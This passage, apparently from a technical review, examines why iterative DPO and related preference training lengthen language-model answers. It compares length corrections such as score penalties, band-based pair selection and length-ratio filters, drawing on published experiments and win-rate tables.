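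Kim and colleagues had more success with a method that does not measure length. They used GPT-4o to infer what kind of answer people had preferred in the original data, such as a concise one or one with more depth. A classifier then assigned such preferences to each new prompt, and an adjustment kept their proportions the same as in the human data. Without the adjustment, the classifier would have assigned a preference for depth in 82% of cases, compared with 65% in the human data. The model received the assigned preferences as instructions when it wrote its answers.

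Over four rounds, the method lengthened answers only from 1,135 to 1,187 characters, while SPA, which it builds on, had added about 1,000. Its length-controlled win rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.1% for plain iterative DPO. This suggests that some of the drift in length comes from repeatedly reinforcing the most common preference, and that a developer can reduce it by stating when that preference applies.

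### What shorter answers may cost

Storm-7B did not improve on every test. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. On Arena-Hard, it scored lower than a model trained with a single round of DPO.

The length term may have contributed to the fall on GSM8K, because a model often needs to write out intermediate steps to reach the right answer. Preference training might also have made the model worse at mathematics even without a length term. Such training does not always have this effect. GSM8K accuracy rose over three rounds of DPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though they used a different starting model and reward model.

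*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of large language models, provides more direct evidence. The Ling developers found that length-regularised DPO shortened answers, but plain DPO performed better overall, especially in mathematics and coding. The length term applies the same penalty per token to an email as to a proof, and they concluded that it can penalise length that a complex task needs.

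One alternative is to set a different target length for each prompt. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO raised the average length of a corporate model's answers on a Russian benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the developers reduced each answer's reward according to the ratio between its length and that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt. This allows longer answers to hard questions that need them. They also made the penalty for moving away from the reference model ten times as strong. Without the stronger penalty, reward scores rose while quality on their benchmarks stagnated.

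Penalising length can also make a model less accurate and more confident as its answers get shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scored ones more likely. A penalty on every token cut the average answer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

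A likely reason is that cautious wording makes answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the harm. The experiment changed the reward directly, unlike DPO's length term, so it is unclear how far the result applies to that term. But it shows why answer length and win rate are not enough to judge a correction.

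### Whether longer answers are better

Verbosity drift is a problem if much of the extra length has no value, but readers may want the extra detail, in which case a length correction would hide a real improvement. Hu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked 25 researchers and professionals in the technology industry to compare different versions of GPT-4's answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones 61.6% of the time with these readers and 65.8% with GPT-4 as the judge. Concise answers won only 10.8% of the time with the readers and 16.0% with the judge.

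The judge did not reward length alone, either. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%. They argue that longer answers usually win because they contain more information.

But longer output does not help with every task. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO increased a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's average output from 6,273 to 7,839 tokens, while its performance on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell substantially.

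To test how much of DPO's benefit depends on length, Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that compares answers of similar length. For every instruction, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The benchmark pairs the tested model's answer with the reference from the same interval, so an answer of 310 words is paired with the reference of 200 to 400 words. GPT-4 then judges the pair as usual.

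They applied this to TÜLU 2, a family of open models with versions from before and after DPO training. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Model size | Average words before DPO | Average words after DPO | Gain on ordinary AlpacaEval | Gain with matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 | 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13 billion | 193 | 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 billion | 184 | 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 |

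Matching lengths reduced the gain at every size but did not remove it. For the 7B model, about two-thirds of the gain in percentage points remained. The reduction looks larger in odds, which account for the different starting rates. DPO multiplied the 7B model's odds of winning by 2.4 on the ordinary benchmark (from a win rate of 3.60% to 8.33%) and by 1.6 with matched lengths (5.84% to 9.04%). By either measure, DPO seems to have improved the answers as well as lengthened them.

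The matching is only approximate, because each interval is 200 words wide. An answer that grows from 210 to 390 words is still compared with the same reference, so any advantage from the added length counts towards the matched gain. But an answer that grows from 190 to 210 words moves to a new interval, where the reference is much stronger. GPT-4's references of up to 200 words won 20.7% of the time against its ordinary answers, and those of 200 to 400 words won 47.3%. The average TÜLU 2 answer was close to this boundary before DPO, so both effects probably influenced the results.

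Matching answers by length also can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model writes 500 words for a question that needs 50, the benchmark compares its answer with another of similar length, so the model loses little if the extra words are padding and gains little if they are useful. The 1.53 points that the 7B model lost through matching may therefore reflect detail that helped readers as well as the judge's bias. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the references, and the method does not control for format.

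Hu and colleagues did not test Storm-7B, but some of their reference answers were about as long as its answers. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, references averaging 708 words won 71.2% of the time, and those averaging 913 words won 67.0%. The answers from plain iterative DPO were 5,600 characters long, or roughly 900 to 1,000 words. Training had probably lengthened them past the point where extra length raises the win rate, even with a judge that favours long answers.

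## Subtracting length from the score until the pairs balance

Correcting the scores for length before pairs are selected can change which answers are paired. A length term in the loss can't bring back answer B once best-versus-worst selection has paired E with A. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) subtracted a fixed amount per character from every score, choosing the amount so that chosen and rejected answers had almost the same average length.

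### A model that scores its own answers

The DICE method uses no separate reward model. It starts from a model already trained with DPO and scores new answers with that model's implicit reward. In each round, the latest model writes 16 answers to every prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scored answers form the pair. The implicit reward uses the latest model as the policy and the previous round's model as the reference.

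On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. GPT-4o may favour long answers too, so this agreement doesn't rule out a length bias in the implicit reward.

The length bias was large. Without a correction, the chosen answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. By the earlier formula, groups of 16 would produce that gap if lengths had a standard deviation of 500 characters and a correlation of 0.58 with the score. Dong and colleagues measured correlations of only 0.06 and 0.19 in their reward models.

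Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from annotators who prefer verbose answers. Yet they found almost no average length gap in UltraFeedback, the preference data behind both of their starting models. DPO may have enlarged a slight preference in that data, as it did for Park and colleagues. The implicit reward also tends, by construction, to rise with length on answers the policy itself wrote. DICE scores such answers, so some of the bias probably comes from the form of the score rather than from the labels.

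### Searching for the penalty

The length-penalised score is

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y;\alpha) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$$

where |y| is the answer's length in characters. To find α, the developer tries a value, subtracts the penalty from every score, picks the best and worst answer in each group again, and measures the average length gap. After trying many values, the developer keeps the one that brings the average closest to zero:

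$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big|\, E\big[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,\big] \Big|$$

The model has to score each answer only once, so testing another α takes a little arithmetic, whereas tuning the coefficient of a length term in the loss means training a new model for every value. Chen and colleagues chose an α of 0.023 per character, which changed the average length gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

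Two penalties applied to the example group show how the pair changes.

| Answer | Length (characters) | Original score | Penalty of 0.0005 | Penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| B | 1,400 | 2.9 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| C | 1,700 | 2.6 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| D | 2,100 | 3.0 | 1.95 | 0.90 |
| E | 2,600 | 3.1 | 1.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 0.0005, best-versus-worst selection picks B over A, and the length gap falls from 1,500 characters to 300. With a penalty of 0.001, it picks B over E, and the gap is −1,200. The larger penalty overcorrects, since E had the highest original score and training would now push the model away from it only because it is long.

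No penalty brings this group's gap to exactly zero. The gap is 1,500 characters for any penalty below about 0.00017, 300 for penalties between that and about 0.00073, and −1,200 for larger ones. Over thousands of groups these jumps largely average out, so the search can bring the average gap close to zero.

The bell-curve model from earlier shows what the search is looking for. Let c be the correlation between score and length within a group, and let σ_r and σ_L be their standard deviations. The average gap is zero when the penalised score has no correlation with length, which happens at

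$$\alpha^{*} = c\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L}$$

The penalty that balances the pairs is the slope of the straight line that best predicts score from length. In the example group it is 0.0006 per character, which also puts B ahead of A. Subtracting it leaves only the part of the score that length doesn't predict. Doubling the penalty changes the original correlation c to −c, so in this model the gap would be as large as at the start, but reversed.

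The slope depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer can't reuse 0.023 with another reward model. Chen and colleagues also had a language model grade answers from 0 to 5, and the best penalty for those grades was zero. The grades could still have had a length bias. With 16 answers and only six possible grades, many answers tie, and even a tiny penalty breaks every tie in favour of the shorter answer. The average gap could then jump from somewhat positive to strongly negative, which would make zero the best option.

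### Shorter answers and higher win rates

To test the penalty, Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model built on Mistral-7B, for one round each with no penalty, the fitted penalty and twice the fitted penalty. They ran each setting once with only newly generated pairs and once with an even mix of new pairs and original UltraFeedback pairs. Before this training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%.

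| Pairs | Penalty per character | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 0 | 2,570 | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Generated only | 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Generated only | 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Mixed | 0 | 2,600 | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Mixed | 0.023 | 1,848 | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Mixed | 0.046 | 1,185 | 14.9% | 10.8% |

Without a penalty, training on generated pairs raised the raw win rate by almost five points but the length-controlled rate by less than one. With the fitted penalty, answers were 18% shorter and both rates were higher. The higher raw rate is the more convincing result because the judge tends to prefer longer answers. The evidence from the mixed pairs is weaker because the length-controlled rate rose but the raw rate fell.

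Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters on the generated pairs, and both win rates fell well below those with the fitted penalty. This fits the bell-curve calculation, in which the double penalty makes the chosen answers about 1,000 characters shorter than the rejected ones. Adding the UltraFeedback pairs alone did not shorten answers, even though their average length gap was close to zero, apparently because half the data still had a large gap.

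Chen and colleagues also compared DICE with the length-regularised loss on the generated pairs. With a coefficient of 0.05, the loss produced answers about as short as DICE's, at 2,030 characters, but its length-controlled win rate was only 16.0%. With 0.02, the win rate was 16.3% and the answers were no shorter than without correction. This result would make sense if many groups contain a better pair that only a change in the scores can select. However, they tried only two coefficients, and a wider search might have narrowed the difference.

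The full method refits the penalty in each round and mixes in some original pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. In the third round, the rates fell to 14.0% and 20.6% despite the length balancing. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts caused the decline.

### Gaps that cancel out

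The two answers in a pair can differ in length even when the average gap across pairs is zero. For example, gaps of 1,200 and −1,200 characters average to zero. In the bell-curve model, the fitted penalty makes the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers independent, so the absolute gap averages 1.13 standard deviations of length. If that standard deviation is 500 characters, the average absolute gap in a balanced dataset is about 560 characters.

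These length differences do little harm if they are random, because long answers are then as common among the rejected as among the chosen. They matter more if they follow a pattern. If the chosen answers are longer for requests for advice and shorter for programming questions, the average gap could be zero while the model learns to pad its advice and leave explanations out of its code. A developer can check for this by measuring the gap separately for each kind of prompt.

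Another safeguard is to discard every pair in which one answer is more than, say, 1.5 times as long as the other. This caps the gap within each pair but doesn't balance lengths on average, so the chosen answer could still be 40% longer in every remaining pair. One could combine the two rules by applying the penalty before selecting pairs and the cap afterward.

A target of zero also assumes that quality and length are unrelated among answers to the same prompt. In the example group, a penalty of 0.0005 lowers E's score by 0.6 points more than B's, whether E's extra 1,200 characters are repetition or a necessary warning. If longer answers are somewhat better on average, the fitted penalty removes that part of the quality signal along with the bias. The readers in Hu and colleagues' study preferred detailed answers more often than not, so a small positive gap may be a better target for some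 uses. The same search would work for any target, but the developer can't tell from the scores alone which one is right.

### A fixed penalty

Dong and colleagues had used a simpler version of this correction in their three-round experiment. They subtracted 0.001 points per character from the reward model's scores and did not adjust the amount to balance the pairs.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 0.001 |
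|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Score on Arena-Hard | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| Average answer length on Arena-Hard (unit not given) | 656 | 382 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.6% | 66.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 60.8% | 62.4% |

Answers became 42% shorter, and the length-controlled win rate rose by almost seven points. But the Arena-Hard score, which is not corrected for length here, fell by seven points. Dong and colleagues think this benchmark favours long answers. They note that the model trained with UltraRM-13B, which wrote the longest answers, beat the concise model on Arena-Hard (24.3 against 22.1) even though its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 20.7%.

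Another possibility is that difficult technical questions need longer answers. The small fall in mathematics fits that explanation, but the small gains on both programming tests do not. The judge's preference for length therefore probably explains at least part of the drop. DICE raised length-controlled Arena-Hard scores for both of its starting models, but Chen and colleagues did not report Arena-Hard results for a version without the penalty, so their work doesn't settle the matter.

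The penalty of 0.001 was probably too large to balance the pairs. Given the correlation of 0.06 that Dong and colleagues measured and a standard deviation of 500 characters in length, 0.001 would balance the pairs only if scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 8 points. That much spread is unlikely among answers from one model, because under the Bradley-Terry model a lead of 8 points means that a rater is almost certain to prefer the higher-scored answer. The chosen answers were therefore probably shorter than the rejected ones on average, at least in the first round.

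Such an overcorrection can still help, because DPO may lengthen answers even when the pairs are balanced, and a negative gap counteracts that growth. In DICE, a penalty twice the fitted one was too large, but Chen and colleagues tested no penalty between the two.

In the four-round experiment by Kim and colleagues, a length penalty on the scores shortened the average answer only from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 13.1% to 12.2%. One likely reason for the small effect is that their model wrote just two answers per prompt. A penalty can then reverse which answer is chosen, but there is no better-matched pair to use instead. If it reverses few labels, the data barely changes, and each reversal marks as chosen the answer that the reward model scored lower. A group of five or more answers usually offers other pairs to choose from.

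### A separate penalty for each language

A single length penalty is harder to justify when the prompts are in several languages, since the same content can take more characters in one language than in another. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits α separately for each language. With a single α, a positive length gap in German could cancel a negative one in Spanish.

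They wanted to carry preferences learned in English over to other languages. A Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on English data wrote ten answers to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. To score a German answer, for example, they computed its implicit reward using the English version of the prompt and an instruction to reply in German. They then subtracted the length penalty and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

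| Model | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,695 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| One round, no penalty | 2,474 | 14.3% | 23.1% |
| One round, fitted penalties | 2,024 | 16.5% | 21.9% |

The penalties removed 58% of the growth in length. They raised the length-controlled win rate in all five languages and lowered the raw rate in every language except French. In English, training without a penalty reduced the length-controlled rate from 17.2% to 16.8%, while training with one raised it to 20.5%. A developer who looked only at raw win rates would have chosen the model without the penalty.

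Even with the penalties, answers grew by 19% in one round. Yang and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers, so DPO may not be the only cause. But the result fits the earlier experiments, in which answers grew even after researchers cut both answers in each pair to the same length.

In the second round, the choice of reference model in the score also affected length. Answers averaged 2,371 characters when the reference was the previous round's model and 2,255 when it was the original fine-tuned model from before DPO. Using the original model as the reference also gave a higher length-controlled win rate, 18.2% against 16.7%. Yang and colleagues argue that updating the reference along with the policy lets the scores drift towards the model's biases, including its bias towards longer answers.

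### Adjusting scores by relative length

A penalty per character can be too harsh when answers to a prompt vary widely in length for good reasons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, describes an adjustment that depends only on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group. NVIDIA used it in online reinforcement learning, where the scores update the model directly, without preference pairs. The adjustment mainly targeted the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which accounted for most of the growth in length and was not part of the reward model's input.

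For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. The shortest gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between according to their length:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Here ℓ_i is the length of response i. NVIDIA then subtracts the group's average weight, so that the adjustments add up to zero, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the score. It does this separately for the lengths of the reasoning and the answer.

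In the example group, the length adjustment adds 0.23 points to A and 0.13 to B, and subtracts 0.27 from E. B then has the highest score, at 3.03, and A still has the lowest, at 2.23, so a preference pair built from these scores would again be B over A.

The adjustments for the shortest and longest answers in a group always differ by 0.5 points, however far apart their lengths are. This prevents a very long answer to a hard question from receiving an enormous penalty. But the adjustments still differ by 0.5 points when the lengths differ by only 20 characters, where a per-character penalty would have little effect.

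NVIDIA also gives a bonus of 0.5 points to the response with the shortest reasoning and another to the one with the shortest answer, but only if the response's original score is in roughly the top fifth of its group. In the example, A is the shortest answer but has the lowest score, so it gets no bonus. This condition makes the model less likely to learn to write short but poor answers.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The report does not separate the effect on reasoning from the effect on answers, or compare the method with a per-character penalty. The result is therefore evidence that relative length control can work in reinforcement learning, but the 30% figure can't be used to estimate how much the method would shorten the answers of a model trained with DPO.

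## Choosing the shortest of the near-best answers

A length penalty changes the score of every answer in a group. A developer can instead leave the scores unchanged and use length only to choose between answers that score about the same. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* while training a model that grades its own answers. They built on a method in which answers more than doubled in length over two rounds of DPO.

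### Growth in the earlier method

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to grade them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on examples of answering and grading, then had it write four answers to each prompt. The model gave each answer three grades out of 5, and the answers with the highest and lowest average grades became the preference pair.

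| Model | Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,092 | 9.9% |
| After one round | 1,552 | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% |

The paper doesn't give the unit for length, but AlpacaEval lengths are normally in characters. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers may have contributed to the higher win rates, and they had no length-controlled win rate to check this. The researchers also preferred the later models' answers in their own blind comparison on 50 instructions, so quality may have improved too.

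The grading instructions reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information". Answers still grew by 64% in the second round, so asking a judge to value concision is not enough to stop them from getting longer.

### The selection rule

Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest scores in a group, and let ρ be a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. An answer counts as near-best if its score is in the range

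$$\big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big]$$

The shortest answer in this band becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the longest one in the corresponding band at the bottom:

$$\big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]$$

Each band covers a fraction ρ of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. If ρ is 0, the rule is the same as best-versus-worst selection.

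Scores in the example group run from 2.0 to 3.1, a range of 1.1 points. With ρ at 0.2, the top band starts at 2.88 and contains B, D and E. B is the shortest, so it becomes the chosen answer. The bottom band ends at 2.22 and contains only A. The next table shows the pair for several values of ρ.

| ρ | Pair | Length gap (characters) | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E over A | 1,500 | 1.1 |
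| 0.1 | D over A | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | B over A | 300 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | B over A | 300 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | B over C | −300 | 0.3 |
| 1 | A over E | −1,500 | −1.1 |

When ρ is 1, both bands contain the whole group, so the rule selects the shortest answer as chosen and the longest as rejected, whatever their scores. At lower values, the chosen answer scores at most ρ times the group's score range below the best answer, and the rejected answer at most ρ times the range above the worst. The chosen answer's score therefore exceeds the rejected answer's by at least 1 − 2ρ of the range, which is 60% when ρ is 0.2 and 20% when it is 0.4. A penalty per character does not limit how much score can be given up for a shorter answer.

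Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change which answers fall in the bands, so the developer doesn't have to adjust ρ to the reward model's scoring scale. But the right band width still depends on how strongly the scores are biased towards length.

The bell-curve model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much this rule reduces the length gap. The shorter of two answers with similar scores is, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations of length below the pair's mean. If both bands contain two answers, the rule therefore reduces the gap by about 1.1 standard deviations. In groups of seven, that would cancel the gap produced by a correlation of about 0.4 between score and length. At the correlation of 0.19 that Dong and colleagues measured for UltraRM-13B, the gap would close if about half of the groups had a second answer in each band. Much wider bands would make the chosen answers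 shorter than the rejected ones on average.

### Tuning the width

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds, with 5,000 prompts in each. The model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each one 11 times. In the first two rounds, it also compared its judgments with one another, and the researchers used DPO on the preferred judgments to train it to grade better. The method is named for this second level of judging.

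They tested the width of the band in the fourth round of a simpler version without the training in grading. In the last row, a filter that discards pairs whose chosen answer exceeds 2,500 characters replaces the rule.

| Fourth-round selection | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the fourth round | 1,967 | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| ρ = 0 | 2,063 | 34.7% | 36.1% |
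| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 32.9% | 33.3% |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 shortened answers by 12% and lowered the raw win rate by about four points, while the length-controlled win rate rose by about one point. On a benchmark of 805 instructions, chance can move a win rate by one or two points, so the table doesn't show which width gives the best answers. It does suggest that the rule can shorten answers without a measurable loss of quality at equal length.

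Wu and colleagues call the rule essential for preventing growth in length, but the results from this version of the method only weakly support that claim. Its second and third rounds also used a ρ of 0, and the average answer went from 1,983 characters after the first round to 1,940 and then 1,967. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote long answers, and plain DPO had not lengthened them in other experiments either.

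The full method needed a larger ρ to keep answers from getting longer. With ρ at 0, its fourth round would have increased the average length from 2,064 characters to 2,212. The average still rose to 2,127 with ρ at 0.3, but fell to 2,003 with ρ at 0.4. Setting ρ to 0.3 therefore shortened answers by 4% in the full method, compared with 12% in the other version. Wu and colleagues set ρ separately for each round: 0 in the first (with the 2,500-character filter), 0.32 in the second and third, and 0.4 in the fourth.

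Over the four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer grew by only about 100 characters. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1% although answers became slightly shorter, so longer answers can't explain that improvement. Better grading probably accounts for some of the gain, since the simpler version reached only 35.5% and 27.3%.

### Why a slightly lower score costs little

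Wu and colleagues had their final model pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model, then had GPT-4 compare the two. GPT-4's preference matched the final model's 64.5% of the time when ties counted as half a match, and 79.3% when ties were excluded.

If the best and worst answers are that hard to tell apart, two answers near the top will be even harder. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of winning a comparison rise in proportion to the score difference. Under that assumption, an answer at the lower edge of a band with ρ at 0.2 would lose to the top-scored answer 53% to 57% of the time, depending on how ties are counted. With ρ at 0.4, it would lose 56% to 63% of the time, so the loss in quality is more noticeable with the wider band.

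Length bias in the scores makes the shorter answer a better choice than it appears from these figures. If a score is quality plus a bonus for length, the shorter of two answers with the same score has higher quality. If length bias accounts for all of E's lead over B in the example, choosing B sacrifices no quality. GPT-4 may have the same bias, which would inflate its agreement with the model's ranking.

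### When the band lets in a worse answer

The rule does harm when score differences inside the band reflect real differences in quality. If B omits a proof step that E includes, the rule still selects B because B is shorter.

A single very bad answer can also make the band too wide. Suppose the example group had a sixth answer, F, which broke off mid-sentence and scored −3.0. The range would grow from 1.1 points to 6.1, and with ρ at 0.2 the top band would start at 1.88. All five original answers would then count as near-best, and the rule would choose A because it is the shortest, even though it scored lowest of the five.

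A threshold based on rank, like the one in NVIDIA's bonus for concise answers, avoids this problem. A would rank fifth out of six and get no bonus, however low F scored. The drawback is that B would not get the bonus either, because it is not the shortest answer in the group.

Scores that bunch near the maximum cause a similar problem. As Wu and colleagues trained the model to grade, its average grade rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7. If most answers in a group score close to 5 and one scores 3, nearly the whole group falls in the top band, and the choice depends on length. Wu and colleagues found that the five-point scale often produced ties and suggest that a finer scale, or direct comparisons between answers, might work better.

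The original settings may not transfer to other models. In a later replication, *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran the full method on Qwen3-8B with those settings, leaving out only the initial fine-tuning on grading examples. Answers averaged 3,081 characters after the first round and 2,642 after the second, when the original schedule raises ρ from 0 to 0.32. The length-controlled win rate fell from 54.7% after the first round to 52.5% after the fourth, almost exactly the untrained model's rate. The width that kept Llama's answers at a steady length may have been too large for Qwen's, but *SERL* did not test other widths, so the decline could also have another cause.

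### Fixed limits on length

The 2,500-character filter did worse than every setting of the rule on the length-controlled win rate, and worse than ρ = 0.1 on both win rates at almost the same answer length. This is probably in part because the filter discards the prompt along with the pair. In the example, E is longer than 2,500 characters, so the filter removes the whole group, while the rule still yields a pair, with B chosen over A. The filter mostly removes prompts that call for long answers. Pairs under the limit keep their full length gap, so a chosen answer of 2,400 characters can still be paired with a rejected one of 900.

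Limiting the difference in length between the two answers controls the gap more directly, and recent models have been trained on pairs filtered this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a limit of 100 tokens for the chat and multi-turn pairs used to train its non-reasoning model. Some of its pairs were chosen by a GPT judge, and others matched a large model's answer with a small model's. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the two-model pairs.

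The Olmo developers trained models with several limits but do not report separate results for each. They report that length control made answers much shorter and lowered scores on the math tests AIME and MATH. In informal trials, the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers, so they accepted the lower scores.

The lower scores were temporary. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model that had started with shorter answers performed better, and its training was more stable. The developers suspect that, at the 7-billion-parameter size, this was because responses were capped at about 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, so a concise model could do more within the cap. Without figures for the two runs, the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

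A limit on the difference in tokens is strict for long answers but loose for short ones, since it allows a 20-token answer to be paired with a 110-token one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses a maximum length ratio of 1.5, which is loose for long answers and would allow a 1,000-token answer to be paired with a 1,500-token one. The report doesn't include a comparison with unfiltered pairs either.

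The grades are whole numbers, so several answers can tie for the top score, and the procedure then picks one of them at random. Picking the shortest instead would not lower the score, and it would keep more pairs within the 1.5 length limit when the chosen answer would otherwise have been too long.

The filters and the rule have to leave enough difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers for the model to learn from. When the Olmo developers switched to using the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 56.3 to 57.4. A wide bottom band can shrink the difference in quality, because it replaces the worst answer with a longer and possibly better one.

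### Counting only wins over answers of similar length

Ou and colleagues applied a length limit inside reinforcement learning rather than to preference pairs. In their method, SERL, Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares each pair of answers several times. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

The length control module counts a win only if the winner's length is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the loser's. It then multiplies each counted win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a win over a longer answer scores higher than a win over a shorter one.

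If the higher score wins each comparison, the module would count only one of the ten comparisons in the example group, the one in which B beats C. B is 0.82 times as long as C, so it earns 1.21 wins. E beats all four others, but even D is too short compared with E for the win to count, so E gets zero reward, the same as A. An answer of unusual length therefore earns little however good it is. This should help keep lengths stable, but it also discards a lot of information about quality.

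When Ou and colleagues trained the model to summarise news articles, average output stayed at around 600 tokens with the module but soon passed 1,000 without it. They measured win rates after removing other parts of SERL, but for the module they report only length, so its effect on quality is unknown.

On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% and the raw win rate from 55.1% to 69.9%, while the average answer shortened from 3,100 characters to 3,017. Stories, however, became 21% longer than the original model's, although the prompt specified about 200 words.

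## When the model supplies both answers: length normalisation and agreement with the reference model

The answers in a preference pair can come from the model in training or from other models. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, compared the two sources and found that a model wrote much longer answers after training on its own answers. They then trained for several rounds with different losses, and answer length grew most with SimPO, a loss that averages over tokens partly to control length.

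### Replacing other models' answers with the model's own

Shen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 60,000 pairs, starting from the original UltraFeedback data and changing one part of it at a time.

| Prompts | Answers | Ranked by | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Other models | GPT-4 | 1,664 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
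| UltraFeedback | Other models | PairRM | 1,623 | 20.8% | 16.4% |
| UltraFeedback | The model itself | PairRM | 2,198 | 23.7% | 25.2% |
| The model itself | The model itself | PairRM | 2,130 | 26.0% | 28.2% |

Changing the ranker made almost no difference. With PairRM as the ranker, replacing the other models' answers with the model's own raised the average length by 35%, from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.9 points, from 20.8% to 23.7%, which is a third of the rise in the raw win rate. The model therefore seems to have improved, but by much less than the raw win rate suggests.

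The rule for choosing pairs may also have changed. Shen and colleagues describe pairing the best answer with the worst only for the model's own answers, and the standard paired version of UltraFeedback pairs the best answer with any of the others.

How much the answers lengthen also varies between experiments. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained the same model on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the answers that PairRM ranked best and worst out of five for each prompt. DPO increased the average answer length only from 1,676 to 1,808 characters. Meng and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for each method, which may explain part of the difference.

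### Why similar answers might lead to longer ones

Shen and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the two answers in each pair were, with 1 for identical meaning. The average was 0.86 for pairs of the model's own answers and 0.64 for pairs in UltraFeedback. They argue that a reward model ranks such similar answers less reliably. DPO then pushes apart the probabilities of two answers that the model was about equally likely to give, and they suggest that the resulting training steps are too large and make answers long and less informative.

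They hypothesise that similarity leads to verbosity, but the measurements support only the starting point of that hypothesis. Unreliable ranking can't explain longer answers by itself, because a random error favours the shorter answer as often as the longer one. The errors would have to favour longer answers, which could happen if the reward model relied on length whenever two answers were about equally good.

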